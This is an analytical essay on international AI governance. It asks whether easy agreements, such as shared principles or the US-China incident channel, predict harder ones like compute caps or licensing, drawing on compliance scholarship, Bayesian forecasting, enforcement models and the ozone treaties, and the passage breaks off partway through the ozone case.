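# Does Progress on Easy AI Agreements Predict Progress on Hard Ones?

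## What is being inferred, and from which agreements

International AI governance consists of the declarations, treaties, standards and national laws through which governments try to manage the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) across borders. It is young and mostly voluntary. The AI principles of the OECD, a group of mainly rich democracies, have 47 adherents, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). In February 2026, 86 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration in New Delhi calling for secure and trustworthy AI. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reported that it contained no concrete commitments, though it did highlight some voluntary projects, including one to pool research capabilities. The United States and China have also made agreements directly with each other.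 In September they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), and in November Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI.

Some observers read agreements like these as a sign of what comes next. The simplest inference is that because states have signed AI principles, a treaty capping compute is becoming likely. Compute is the computing power used to train or run AI models, and a compute cap is a legal limit on how much compute may go into training a model or be held by any one actor. A similar inference is that because AI companies cooperate voluntarily with governments, licensing is becoming likely. Licensing would forbid anyone to build or release an AI model without a government's permission.

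States have signed the principles, but people dispute whether this predicts progress on harder agreements. Those who infer that it does can mean two different things.

### Evidence of willingness, or a cause of it

In the evidential version, the easy agreement shows that the parties were already able and willing to cooperate on AI, even if signing it changes nothing. Similarly, passing a driving test doesn't make anyone a better driver, but it gives an insurer information about how well they drive.

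In the causal version, the early agreement produces something that later negotiators can use. That might be an institution with a staff and a budget, trust between officials who have worked together, or knowledge, such as a tested method for measuring what a model can do. Anyone who holds this version should be able to identify what the agreement produced and show who used it.

An easy agreement can show that governments are willing to cooperate, or make later negotiations easier, without doing both. A government might sign a declaration only because signing requires nothing of it, which makes the signature poor evidence of willingness. The secretariat that the declaration sets up might still make a harder treaty easier to negotiate ten years later. A signature can also reveal real willingness even if the agreement itself has no effect on later negotiations.

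One weakness of the evidential version is that people may support an easy agreement because it is easy. In *AI Dialogue with China*, the R Street Institute, an American think tank, favours dialogue and voluntary norms with China because they do not require any party to hold back its own progress, and it wants negotiators to avoid binding commitments "at all costs". If officials in Washington reason the same way, their agreement to voluntary norms is not evidence that they would accept a cap.

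The November agreement on military AI illustrates the problem. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called it one of the major achievements of the president's trip and said it had "nothing to do with competition" between the two countries. On the Monday of that week, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese entities rent. A cap would regulate compute, and the United States was tightening its own controls on a rival's compute rather than negotiating limits for both countries. The agreement is still weak evidence that a treaty is possible, because leaders who could not agree on one sentence about AI would be unlikely to agree on a treaty.

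### Easy and hard agreements

The most useful measure for sorting agreements into easy and hard ones comes from political science. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, defined the depth of cooperation as the size of the change that a treaty demands in states' behaviour, compared with how they would have acted if it did not exist. If a treaty obliges its members to cut a pollutant by 30 percent, and new technology would have cut it by 25 percent anyway, the treaty's depth is the remaining five percentage points. Nobody can observe what states would have done without the treaty, and Downs and colleagues admitted that the available stand-ins, the state of affairs at signing or a projection of the earlier trend, are crude.

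An easy agreement, then, is one that requires the parties to change little of what they would have done anyway. A hard agreement places a substantial burden on parties who would gain by breaking it. An agreement can be burdensome without giving parties a reason to break it. Changing to a common technical standard can be expensive, but once everyone else has changed, a country that goes back to its old standard mostly harms itself. A country that secretly trains a larger model than its rivals do, however, may gain a great deal.

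An agreement's topic and legal form don't reliably indicate its depth. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024, is the only binding international treaty on AI. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes its obligations as principles that each state puts into effect through domestic law, with a choice about how to treat the private sector. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) examined what the convention adds for general-purpose models, the kind behind today's chatbots and agents. Eight of the twenty jurisdictions had negotiated or signed it, and none of them took on a duty aimed at such models by doing so. The convention may well require more of a state with weak human-rights law, but for the developers of the most powerful systems it is shallow despite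 being binding.

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran is the opposite case. Its parties made political commitments and signed no treaty, but Iran gave up most of its enriched uranium and admitted international inspectors in exchange for sanctions relief. In *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, the AI policy writer Anton Leicht loosely calls the deal a treaty and judges that Iran mostly complied, but notes that the deal did not last.

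Hard agreements depend on verification and enforcement, which easy ones can largely do without. Verification is how parties check that others keep an agreement. Enforcement is any harm that parties can expect to suffer for breaking it, whether a sanction, the collapse of the deal or a damaged reputation. Downs and colleagues argued that deeper agreements need more enforcement.

Another promise from 2015 had neither. The United States and China pledged not to steal trade secrets through hacking, or knowingly support such theft, to help their own companies. This was a demanding promise for any government that profited from such theft. In *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat who now works on AI safety, calls it short-lived and unenforceable, partly because neither side trusted the other to judge "intent". Parties can promise far more depth than they deliver,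 and a forecaster who counts signed texts will see only the depth promised.

### Where AI measures fall

The table sorts the main AI proposals from shallow to deep. Research access has two rows because giving academics computing time and letting outsiders test an unreleased model impose quite different burdens.

| Measure | Who bears a cost | What someone would have to check | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
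| Shared principles | Almost nobody | Nothing definite enough to check | Very low |
| Computing for academics | Taxpayers, or companies that donate computing time | Whether the promised time reaches researchers | Low |
| Model access for outside testers | Developers, through delay and the risk of leaks | Whether testers get the model that the company will release, and long enough with it | Low if voluntary, higher if compulsory |
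| Transparency duties | Developers, who disclose incidents and technical details that rivals can use | Whether a company has left something out | Medium |
| Licensing | Developers whose models the government delays or refuses, and their investors and customers | Whether anyone trains or releases a model without permission | High |
| Compute caps | Leading developers, chip makers and the states that host them | Where the chips are and what they are running | Very high |

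These placements are rough, and the details of a measure can move it a row or two. Access for testers is the best example. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), a *Forbes* article reposted by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), reports that a US executive order of June 2026 rejects mandatory licensing and directs agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers give the government up to 30 days with a model before release. The international oversight that Leicht discusses would give third parties access to the training process and to a model's confidential weights (the numbers that make up the trained system). Leicht considers this politically untenable for both great powers at present. Both arrangements count as "access for testers", but progress on the first is weak evidence that the second will follow.

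Governments could also agree completely on how to measure compute and be no nearer to limiting it. The GCSP article reports a rough consensus, from South Korea to China, that models need extra scrutiny once their training takes around 10²⁶ FLOP (a count of the arithmetic operations performed). Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) use FLOP thresholds to restrict training in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Their draft treaty, written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, so it contains both a compute cap and something close to a licence. The cap is a hundredth of the level at which the other governments would apply extra scrutiny. By the draft's estimate, DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025,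 took about four times the permitted amount.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under their agreement the United States would give up its lead in AI, inspections could leak sensitive information, and industry and financial markets would bear costs. The agreement would also confine any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, to monitored facilities.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that international compute proposals depend on verification tools that do not yet exist at the standard governance would require, such as meters built into chips and cryptographic proof that a training run obeyed the rules. Scher and colleagues still consider verification practical, because frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips and inspectors could begin by visiting them in person. If they are right, the obstacle is less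 the technology than getting two wary governments to allow inspectors into their data centres. Enforcement looks even weaker than verification. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers an agreement between NATO members and China in which no signatory can shut down another's AI development, and concludes that the great powers would comply mainly to protect their reputations.

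### Who draws the inference, and who does not

Few writers state the inference as directly as the opening example. They tend to make a causal claim instead, that easier agreements lay a foundation for harder ones. Kimmel recommends that the United States and China begin with the most tractable topics, where the available effort is likely to produce results soon, and writes that exchanging information on shared interests "can build a foundation for more ambitious arrangements". The same passage calls treaties unlikely in the near term. The GCSP article describes the historical pattern more confidently. It says that states start with narrow risk reduction "and the architecture grows from there", and gives civil aviation and nuclear safety as examples, though the architecture it envisages is a set of compatible national rules with no central regulator. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*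 (2025) comes closest to the full inference. It treats soft law, meaning agreed rules without legal force, as a way to build trust and shared norms that "can lay the foundation for more binding global arrangements".

Kimmel also asked seven former US officials who had taken part in government talks with China, and six people from AI safety or unofficial dialogues, to rate twelve possible topics for feasibility and value. Only two topics scored above 50 percent for feasibility among the former officials: using new models to repair flaws in open-source software, and nuclear risk, on which the two governments already had an agreement. The second group was more hopeful about nearly everything. Thirteen people drawn largely from one man's contacts are weak evidence, but the experienced negotiators rated a topic with an existing agreement among the most feasible. This suggests that success on a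 topic may make more success on the same topic likely, but it doesn't support the idea that success spreads to harder topics.

Leicht is sceptical of the causal version. He expects early bargains to lose their value as governments realise what AI can do. Technical officials negotiate a text while the subject is marginal. Once it becomes important, ministers and heads of government take over, and they have little reason to trust compromises that other people reached with other priorities in mind. His example is the EU's AI Act, which began as technical market regulation and nearly failed once AI became a prominent political issue. He expects serious agreements to be narrow and negotiated hurriedly in crises, though he grants that temporary treaties have often prepared the way for broader institutions. His argument is a strong objection to relying on trust or half-finished bargains, because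 both depend on who is in office. It applies less well to knowledge gained from early agreements, since a reliable test for whether a model can help to build a biological weapon remains useful after the officials who commissioned it have gone.

### Four questions for every case

The only evidence of how often easy agreements lead to hard ones is historical, and it is easy to misread because a later treaty makes the earlier one look like a first step even when it wasn't one. Asking four questions helps avoid this mistake.

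1. What did the parties agree early, and why was it easy?
2. What did observers expect to follow?
3. What did follow, and when?
4. What caused it?

Answering the second question requires looking at what people said at the time, since people tend to remember their expectations as more accurate than they were. The fourth question is the hardest, and without an answer to it, the other three provide only a sequence of dates.

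In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi made the first US-Chinese agreement on AI, which was to keep it out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. This was probably easy because neither government wanted a machine to decide whether to use them. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security advisor, saw the agreement as "a breaking of the seal", a sign that the two countries could do something about AI together. He urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue, but by his account in *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), they did not seem particularly interested. Little further cooperation followed until May 2026, when the two governments agreed to restart talks, and the incident channel followed in September. The same article attributes the revival to alarm in both capitals over Mythos, a new model from the American company Anthropic with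 unusual hacking ability. So although the dates alone make the 2024 agreement look like the first of three steps, it may only have made talks easier to restart.

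## Why success on an easy agreement may say little about a hard one

Sullivan took the 2024 agreement on nuclear command as a promising sign. An easy agreement is good evidence that a hard one is possible only if three things are true:

1. The easy agreement would probably have failed if the hard one were out of reach.
2. The two agreements face the same obstacles.
3. The same parties decide on both.

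The claim about failure matters most, and the other two are mainly reasons to believe it. If distrust could block both a statement of principles and a compute cap, and the same leaders had to overcome it each time, their agreement on the principles is some evidence that they could agree on the cap. But if the principles never required any trust, agreeing on them is very little evidence about the cap.

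### How far a signature should move a forecast

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. In its odds form, it is:

*odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio*

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Suppose, for illustration, that a forecaster puts the chance that a hard agreement is within reach at 10 percent, or odds of 1 to 9. She thinks an easy agreement has a 95 percent chance of success if the hard one is within reach and a 90 percent chance if it is not. The likelihood ratio of success is 95/90, or about 1.06, so success would raise the odds to 1.06 to 9, a probability of about 10.5 percent. The likelihood ratio of failure is 5/10, so failure would halve the odds and cut her estimate to about 5.3 percent.

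The table repeats the calculation with other illustrative figures, always starting from 10 percent.

| Chance of the easy agreement if the hard one is within reach | Chance if it is not | Estimate after success | Estimate after failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | 10.5% | 5.3% |
| 95% | 30% | 26% | 0.8% |
| 80% | 75% | 10.6% | 8.2% |

With the original figures, failure moves the estimate more than nine times as far as success does, because the forecaster expected success with 90.5 percent probability. Her possible later estimates, weighted by their probabilities, must average 10 percent, so a small rise after the likely success balances a large fall after the unlikely failure. Success raises the estimate much only if the easy agreement was doubtful in a world where the hard one was out of reach. If its chance of success in that world was 30 percent, success raises the estimate to 26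 percent.

Failure is less informative when easy agreements often fail for unrelated reasons. For example, a trade dispute can block an AI agreement whose terms nobody objects to. The bottom row allows for such failures, and in that row failure lowers the estimate only to 8.2 percent.

Many easy agreements together provide less evidence than they might seem to, because they are rarely independent. Ten successes, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.06, would raise the estimate from 10 to about 16 percent if they were independent. But if governments sign all ten because they want to look responsible at summits, the ten signatures are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten.

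The 90 percent is the difficult number to estimate, because nobody can observe how governments would have behaved if the hard agreement had been out of reach. The best available guide is how much the easy agreement required of them.

### What a good record of compliance shows

Scholars of international law have argued over a similar inference since the 1990s. States keep most of their treaties, and some scholars took this as a reason to expect states to keep more demanding treaties without much threat of punishment.

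*On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) gives several reasons to presume that states tend to comply with treaties. Officials have little time to reconsider old commitments, so they follow the existing rule by default. States need not join treaties that go against their interests, and negotiators adjust the text until it suits the parties reasonably well. Governments also feel some obligation to obey the law. On this view, states rarely cheat deliberately. They more often fall short because a treaty is ambiguous, they lack the money or staff to carry it out, or economic and social conditions have changed. The remedies are better ways to settle disputes, technical and financial help, and more openness about each state's actions. Critics named this the "managerial" school because it treats broken promises as problems to manage.

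Downs and colleagues accepted that compliance was generally good but rejected what the managerial school inferred from it. They illustrated the mistake with a story. A school board member who supports cuts to music budgets goes to fifteen concerts in her own district, where school orchestras now rehearse 75 percent less, and fifteen in a district that made no cuts. She counts the wrong notes, finds few in either place, and concludes that rehearsals make no difference. But the orchestras in her district may have switched to easier music, such as Haydn instead of Mahler. Unless she accounts for the difficulty of the pieces, she can't tell from her count whether rehearsals matter.

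States choose which treaties to make, and they seldom spend years negotiating one that they expect members to break. A high rate of compliance may therefore show only that states picked treaties that demanded little of them. This distortion is called a selection effect, and it arises because we observe only the agreements that parties were willing to make.

Chayes and Chayes note in a footnote that the members of the International Whaling Convention kept fully to the quotas its commission set, but the whale population still crashed because the quotas were too high. Simmons (1998), in a review of this literature titled *Compliance with International Agreements*, points out a similar problem with international court rulings. Governments that are willing to make concessions are the most likely to submit to a court, so their compliance is weak evidence of how other governments would behave.

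Cold War arms control fits the pattern too. The interim agreement from the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) froze launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles when the United States was building none, and it let the Soviet Union finish those under construction. According to Downs and colleagues, the second SALT agreement allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent. Both governments could keep these promises without changing their plans much.

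The selection argument has limits. Chayes and Chayes called the tendency to comply an assumption, useful to people who want to make treaties work better, and said nobody could prove it or the opposite view. They did not claim to have measured a rate of compliance. Some cases from the end of the Cold War also fit the selection argument poorly. The START treaty, for example, cut the nuclear warheads it covered by about 40 percent without strong enforcement provisions. Downs and colleagues replied that the Soviet political system was disappearing, so its earlier behaviour was a poor guide to what it would have done without a treaty. They may be right, but the same reply could be used to dismiss almost any deep agreement that followed a change of government.

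### From small cuts to large ones

How much punishment an agreement needs depends on what a party could gain by breaking it. *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation* (Downs, 1998) distinguishes two situations that are superficially alike. In a coordination game, the parties need a common rule and nobody benefits from departing from it alone. Examples include rules for international bank transfers, emergencies at sea and notices of nuclear accidents. In a prisoners' dilemma, everyone is better off if all cooperate than if none do, but each party does better still by cheating while the others comply.

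Downs expected new institutions to begin with coordination, because mistrust is greatest at the start and coordination requires the least trust. He pointed to the Association of Southeast Asian Nations and the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum, whose early agreements were often only statements of principle or arrangements for further talks. The new US-Chinese channel for AI incidents closely resembles his example of nuclear accident notices. A compute cap would be a prisoners' dilemma, and the main obstacle to it is the temptation to cheat. That temptation is nearly absent from the channel, so success with the channel wouldn't show whether the two governments can overcome it.

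Downs and colleagues used a model of two trading states to show how quickly this obstacle grows. Without a treaty, each state charges a tariff of 100 percent. A treaty commits both to the same percentage cut, which benefits both, but either could gain for a while by raising its tariff again while the other kept its promise. To prevent this, each threatens to suspend the treaty for a set number of periods if the other cheats. The threat is strong enough if:

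*gain from cheating once ≤ (δ + δ² + … + δᵀ) × value of one period under the treaty*

Here T is the number of periods of punishment, and δ is the discount factor, which measures how much a benefit in the next period is worth today. Downs and colleagues set δ at 0.95, equivalent to an interest rate of about 5 percent. The cheat then loses about 1.85 periods' worth of cooperation from a two-period suspension and 19 from a permanent one.

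In their example, sustaining a 5 percent tariff cut takes two periods of punishment. Permanent suspension, the harshest punishment in the model, sustains a cut of at most 37.19 percent. A treaty requiring a 40 percent cut would collapse even if both states believed that a single violation would end it forever. The limit exists because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of the treaty. Under the approximate utility function in the paper's appendix, doubling the cut quadruples what a state can gain by cheating for one period.

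A successful 5 percent treaty shows that both states take a two-period threat seriously. A 37 percent treaty needs a threat about ten times as severe, and the smaller treaty's success is no evidence that either state could make such a threat credible. How large a step the parties can tolerate therefore depends on how much enforcement they can add, and several years of cooperation at 5 percent do not add any.

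The 37 percent figure depends on the model's assumptions. Impatience would lower it. With a discount factor of 0.8, permanent suspension would deprive the cheat of only four periods' worth of cooperation. The problem may be particularly bad for AI, because a government that expects a secret lead to be decisive may not expect anyone to be able to punish it later.

Governments also have reasons to keep penalties low. Simmons describes a study of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main world trade agreement before 1995. The study found that most members did not want aggressive enforcement because they might one day have to break the rules themselves to satisfy interest groups at home. When trade cooperation deepened, enforcement grew with it. Under GATT, a state that lost a dispute could veto the ruling, and members authorised sanctions only once. GATT's successor, the World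 Trade Organization (WTO), adopts rulings unless every member objects. Downs also found that, among fifty environmental treaties, the deeper ones tended to have stronger enforcement.

Sometimes the parties can make enforcement easier by regulating something else. From 1954 to 1978, states tried to limit the oil that tankers discharged at sea, but ships exceeded the limit many times over. In 1978 the states began to require tankers to carry separate tanks for ballast water, which inspectors could check in port. A port could detain a ship that lacked the right certificate, which cost its owner about $20,000 a day. Compliance became almost perfect, which 24 years of discharge limits had not achieved. The managerial school credited openness for this, but Downs and colleagues answered that openness worked because detention was expensive.

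### Signing with an election in view

*The Political Economy of Weak Treaties* (Battaglini and Harstad, 2016) explains why elected governments might sign a weak treaty even when they are not even partly willing to accept a strong one. A weak treaty may therefore be poor evidence that the governments that signed it would accept a strong one.

In their model, a government negotiates a treaty to cut pollution that harms a foreign country. The treaty includes a sanction for breaking it. An election follows, and the winner decides whether to comply or accept the sanction. Two parties compete, a "green" one that considers compliance a fairly small burden and a "brown" one that considers it a large one. The median voter's view falls between theirs. A strong treaty has a sanction so large that either party would comply. Under a weak treaty, only the green party would comply.

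Suppose, for illustration, that compliance costs the green party 2, the median voter 4 and the brown party 6. A green government that wants to win the election can negotiate a sanction just below 6. The brown party would still break the treaty, so the median voter has a reason to vote green, since complying at a cost of 4 is better than a sanction of nearly 6. A brown government can negotiate a sanction of 2. The green party would still comply, so the median voter has a reason to vote brown, since a sanction of 2 is better than complying at a cost of 4. A strong treaty gives neither party this advantage, because both would behave the same way after the election.

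If winning the election matters enough to the government, it signs a weak treaty whatever the benefit to the foreign country, even when that benefit is too small to justify any treaty. Without the election, the two countries would sign a strong treaty or none. This is the worst case for the evidential version, because the government signs whether or not a strong treaty was possible. Its signature therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1, and a forecaster should ignore it. A forecaster can't rely on ambitious wording either, because in an extended version of the model, governments that sign weak treaties also promise larger cuts than they would without an election.

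The evidence for the model is suggestive at best. Using data on 151 countries and 31 environmental treaties, Battaglini and Harstad found that democracies were more likely to sign, as the model predicts. The model also predicts that treaties signed by democracies reduce carbon dioxide emissions less. Simple regressions showed the opposite, and the predicted pattern appeared only after they controlled for fixed differences between countries. The model also depends on elections, so it may help explain why the United States signs a declaration on AI, but not why China does.

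The people who sign an agreement are often not the people who have to carry it out. Battaglini and Harstad cite a count of eleven agreements that the United States signed between 1989 and 2011 but did not ratify. Chayes and Chayes describe how the United States sponsored negotiations on the law of the sea that lasted more than ten years, and a new administration then rejected the result. Harder subjects also involve more people who can say no. American positions on arms control had to satisfy the State and Defense Departments, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Central Intelligence Agency, among others. A president needs far less support to endorse a set of AI principles. A cap on compute would affect defence planning and the chip industry, and the officials responsible for those may never have had a reason to oppose the principles.

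### How an easy agreement could help to produce a hard one

These objections do little to weaken the causal version. Downs calls those who hold a strong form of this view transformationalists. They believe that talking and sharing information gradually make states want more cooperation. They therefore recommend admitting nearly every state, starting with soft commitments, deciding by near-unanimity and avoiding coercion.

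**Repeated contact.** Governments that expect to deal with each other again have more to lose by cheating. Simmons notes that this works best in small groups that meet often, such as the European Union or the largest members of the WTO. It can also work between individuals. Chayes and Chayes quote the trade lawyer Robert Hudec, who wrote that GATT meetings in the first decade resembled a reunion of the people who had drafted it. Breaking rules they had written themselves would have embarrassed them. Contact can also settle what each side expects of the other, which is central to Keohane's account of international cooperation in *The demand for international regimes* (1982). For any of this to help with a harder agreement, the parties have to value their future dealings and the relationships have to last. Leicht predicts that ministers will push aside the technical officials, in which case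 those relationships would not last.

**Shared information.** Chayes and Chayes write that governments making treaties "explore, redefine, and sometimes discover their interests". Officials who prepare for years of talks may come to see a problem differently. This can produce a hard agreement if ignorance was the obstacle. If Washington and Beijing disagree about whether a model is dangerous, joint testing might bring them closer. If both already think it is powerful and each wants it first, better information could make a cap harder to reach. Downs adds that useful information usually also spreads to countries outside an agreement, and that long talks often change nobody's mind, as in the negotiations between Greece and Turkey over Cyprus.

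**Monitoring bodies.** An early agreement can set up an organisation that later negotiators would otherwise have to create. Some organisations can even deepen an agreement without a new treaty. The founding agreement of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) let its governing board interpret the text, and the IMF used that power to decide that it could attach economic conditions to its loans. But members have to grant such powers at the start, which makes the early agreement harder to reach. A body that only monitors also needs someone to act on what it finds. After the Washington Naval Treaty of the early 1920s, the United States missed most of Japan's violations and did little about the ones it knew of.

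An agreement can create groups that benefit from extending it. As trade grows, exporters gain political influence relative to firms that compete with imports, and they can lobby for further tariff cuts. This happens only if the first agreement changes someone's income, which very shallow agreements don't do. A declaration of AI principles creates no industry, but regular testing of models might, because companies that sell tests would profit if governments made testing compulsory. Developers who dislike the tests would lobby against this.

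The political scientist Ernst Haas used the term "spillover" in the 1950s for the way cooperation in one field can create pressure to cooperate in another. Haas was studying the European Coal and Steel Community, in which six countries had put those industries under a common authority. A shared market in coal and steel works badly if members have conflicting rules on transport or taxes, so the businesses and officials involved had reasons to want wider integration. Spillover needs practical links like these, where cooperating in only one field causes problems that cooperation in another would solve. A central body that can propose the next step also helps. The links between AI agreements are often weak. Governments can share safety research indefinitely without needing a compute cap. A licensing system would have stronger links to compute monitoring, because a regulator has to know who is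 training large models.

Europe is a poor example of an easy agreement leading to a hard one, because the first step was already hard. The six founders gave up control of industries that were central to making weapons, and they went ahead without Britain, which wanted a looser arrangement. Haas himself came to think that theories of regional integration were becoming obsolete.

Even when a hard agreement follows an easy one, something else may have caused it. Downs and colleagues emphasized enforcement, but they thought that changes in technology, prices, domestic politics and ideas had done more for cooperation than enforcement and dispute settlement combined. Reconnaissance satellites made arms control easier by reducing the need for inspectors on the ground. A European commission on marine pollution was able to ban oil-based drilling fluids partly because companies had developed water-based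 ones. Changes like these make a hard agreement easier, and a forecaster who credits the easy agreement instead will expect too much from talks in fields where no such change is coming.

### When an easy agreement relieves the pressure for a hard one

An early agreement can also make a later one less likely. In the opening example, success raised the forecast from 10 to 10.5 percent. If signing the easy agreement reduced the chance of the hard one by a twentieth, the two effects would cancel. If it instead created a useful monitoring body that raised that chance by a twentieth, the gain would roughly double. Even a slight causal effect in either direction matters as much as an evidential effect this small.

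Pressure for a hard agreement can fade simply because leaders have satisfied public concern by signing an easy one. Voters and journalists move on, and opponents of binding rules can say that a solution already exists. Some supporters of easy agreements want this result. The R Street Institute would consider norms with China that remained voluntary a success.

In Battaglini and Harstad's model, a government may keep a treaty weak by investing too little in clean technology that would make compliance cheaper, even when the technology is worth the money. With enough investment, both parties would comply after the election, and the government would lose its advantage over its opponent. A government could similarly announce limits on AI training while underfunding the tools needed to check them. Underfunding could have many other causes, but outsiders can observe it, unlike a government's private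 willingness to accept a cap.

Decision rules can slow progress too. If an agreement includes nearly every state and requires near-unanimity to change, it can move only as fast as its most reluctant members allow. States that want to go further must then either wait or start again in another forum, after spending years on the first.

Chayes and Chayes were more hopeful. They conceded that doubts about compliance may leave negotiators with a looser, more general agreement, but thought this might be "the beginning of increasingly serious and concerted attention to the problem". Negotiators reached such an agreement in the Mediterranean Plan, an effort by coastal states to protect their shared sea, by removing any meaningful limits on dumping and providing no means to enforce the remaining targets. Two decades later, in 1996, pollution had increased and the ecosystem was collapsing, according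 to Downs and colleagues.

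## The ozone layer: a framework treaty followed by deep cuts

The treaties that protect the ozone layer turned out far better than the Mediterranean Plan and are the best evidence that a soft agreement can lead to a demanding one. The ozone layer, in the upper atmosphere, absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans, refrigerators and foam, were rising into the layer and destroying it. In March 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention, which put no limit on CFCs. Thirty months later they agreed in Montreal to halve them, and by the end of 1992 the richer countries had agreed to stop producing them almost entirely.

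The Vienna Convention was a framework convention, a treaty that sets general aims and institutions and leaves specific duties to later treaties called protocols. The Montreal Protocol added such duties. Negotiators later copied this design for climate change.

### An agreement to study the problem

The Vienna Convention obliged its members to take "appropriate measures" against activities likely to damage the ozone layer, but let each government decide what was appropriate. The more definite duties were to cooperate on research, monitor the atmosphere and exchange information. CFCs appeared only in an annex listing substances for scientists to study. The convention also provided for a secretariat, regular conferences and a procedure for adopting protocols. A government could meet nearly all of its duties by continuing research it already funded, so the convention's depth was close to zero.

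The framework treaty was this easy to agree on because the negotiators had taken out the hard part, limits on CFCs. They had been discussing limits since 1982 in talks run by the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), but two blocs had reached a deadlock, each in effect proposing its own existing policy to the other. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries wanted to end most use of CFCs in spray cans. Several of them had already done so at home, so the rule would have required little change from them. The European Community instead proposed a cap on production capacity. Its factories had spare capacity and could have kept increasing their output under the cap.

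Neither side gave way, so the Vienna conference produced a convention but no protocol. It also passed a resolution asking UNEP to reopen the talks and aim for a protocol in 1987.

That resolution is the clearest record of what the participants expected to follow, though it contains only a timetable, not a forecast that anyone would keep to it. The proposals discussed in Vienna were much narrower than what came later. Even the governments that wanted action were concentrating on spray cans, so few can have expected a 50 percent cut across all uses within three years.

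### From a freeze to a phase-out

The Montreal Protocol of 16 September 1987 covered five CFCs and three halons, related gases used in fire extinguishers. Richer countries had to freeze their CFCs at 1986 levels from mid-1989, then cut them by 20 percent from mid-1993 and by 50 percent from mid-1998. Poorer countries with low consumption could delay each step by ten years. The protocol could take effect only after at least eleven states accounting for two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it. It took effect in January 1989.

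| Agreement | CFC limit for richer countries | Other additions |
|---|---|---|
| Vienna, 1985 | None | Research, exchange of information, a procedure for protocols |
| Montreal, 1987 | Half the 1986 level from mid-1998 | Freeze on halons, limits on trade with non-parties |
| London, 1990 | Phase-out by 2000 | Phase-out of two industrial solvents, a fund for poorer countries |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | Phase-out by 1996 | Limits on HCFCs, the first generation of substitutes |
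| Kigali, 2016 | Already phased out | Cuts of 80 to 85 percent in HFCs by 2047 at the latest |

The protocol was fairly easy to tighten. It required the parties to review the limits regularly in light of new science. For substances already on the list, a two-thirds majority could speed up the schedule, and the new schedule bound every party, including those that had voted against it. Only new substances needed a fresh round of ratification. *Using Trade Provisions to Make Environmental Agreements More Dynamic* counts 19 revisions between 1990 and 2018 and 151 states that joined after the protocol took effect.

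The Kigali Amendment went beyond the protocol's original purpose by limiting hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which had replaced CFCs and HCFCs. HFCs do not deplete ozone, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) estimates that the amendment will avoid 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100. By September 2025, 164 parties had ratified it, according to the World Meteorological Organization (WMO). The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that nearly all parties have met their first targets, and that world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024.

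Almost 99 percent of ozone-depleting substances have gone out of use since 1989, according to The Week's *What healing of the ozone layer means for climate crisis*. The atmosphere responds more slowly because CFCs last for decades. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that the level of ozone-depleting chemicals in the Antarctic stratosphere has fallen about a third of the way from its peak around 2000 to its level before the ozone hole. It also cites the 2022 scientific assessment, the latest full one, which found that if policies stay in place, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The full 2026 assessment is due at the end of the year, according to *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), from the US agency NOAA.

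The size of the ozone hole in a single year is a poor measure of how well the cuts have worked. WMO (2026) reported that the 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, but the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years. NOAA (2026) attributed the difference to an unusually strong polar vortex, the ring of wind that traps cold air over Antarctica. The 2026 hole averaged 9.6 million square miles at the height of the season. It would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had still been at their 2000 level.

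The protocol also has a gap that matters more each year. It exempts ozone-depleting substances that factories use up in making other chemicals, because negotiators assumed that only 0.5 percent would escape and that production would decline. In *Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery of the stratospheric ozone layer*, Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) found that these assumptions had proved wrong. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports that such emissions, together with debris from spacecraft, could delay recovery by up to a decade. Even so, few other environmental treaties have achieved anything comparable.

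### What changed minds, and when

The Vienna Convention came before the Montreal Protocol, but the institutions it created could not have helped to produce the protocol. The convention took effect only in September 1988, a year after governments had signed the protocol, and its members first met as a conference in 1989.

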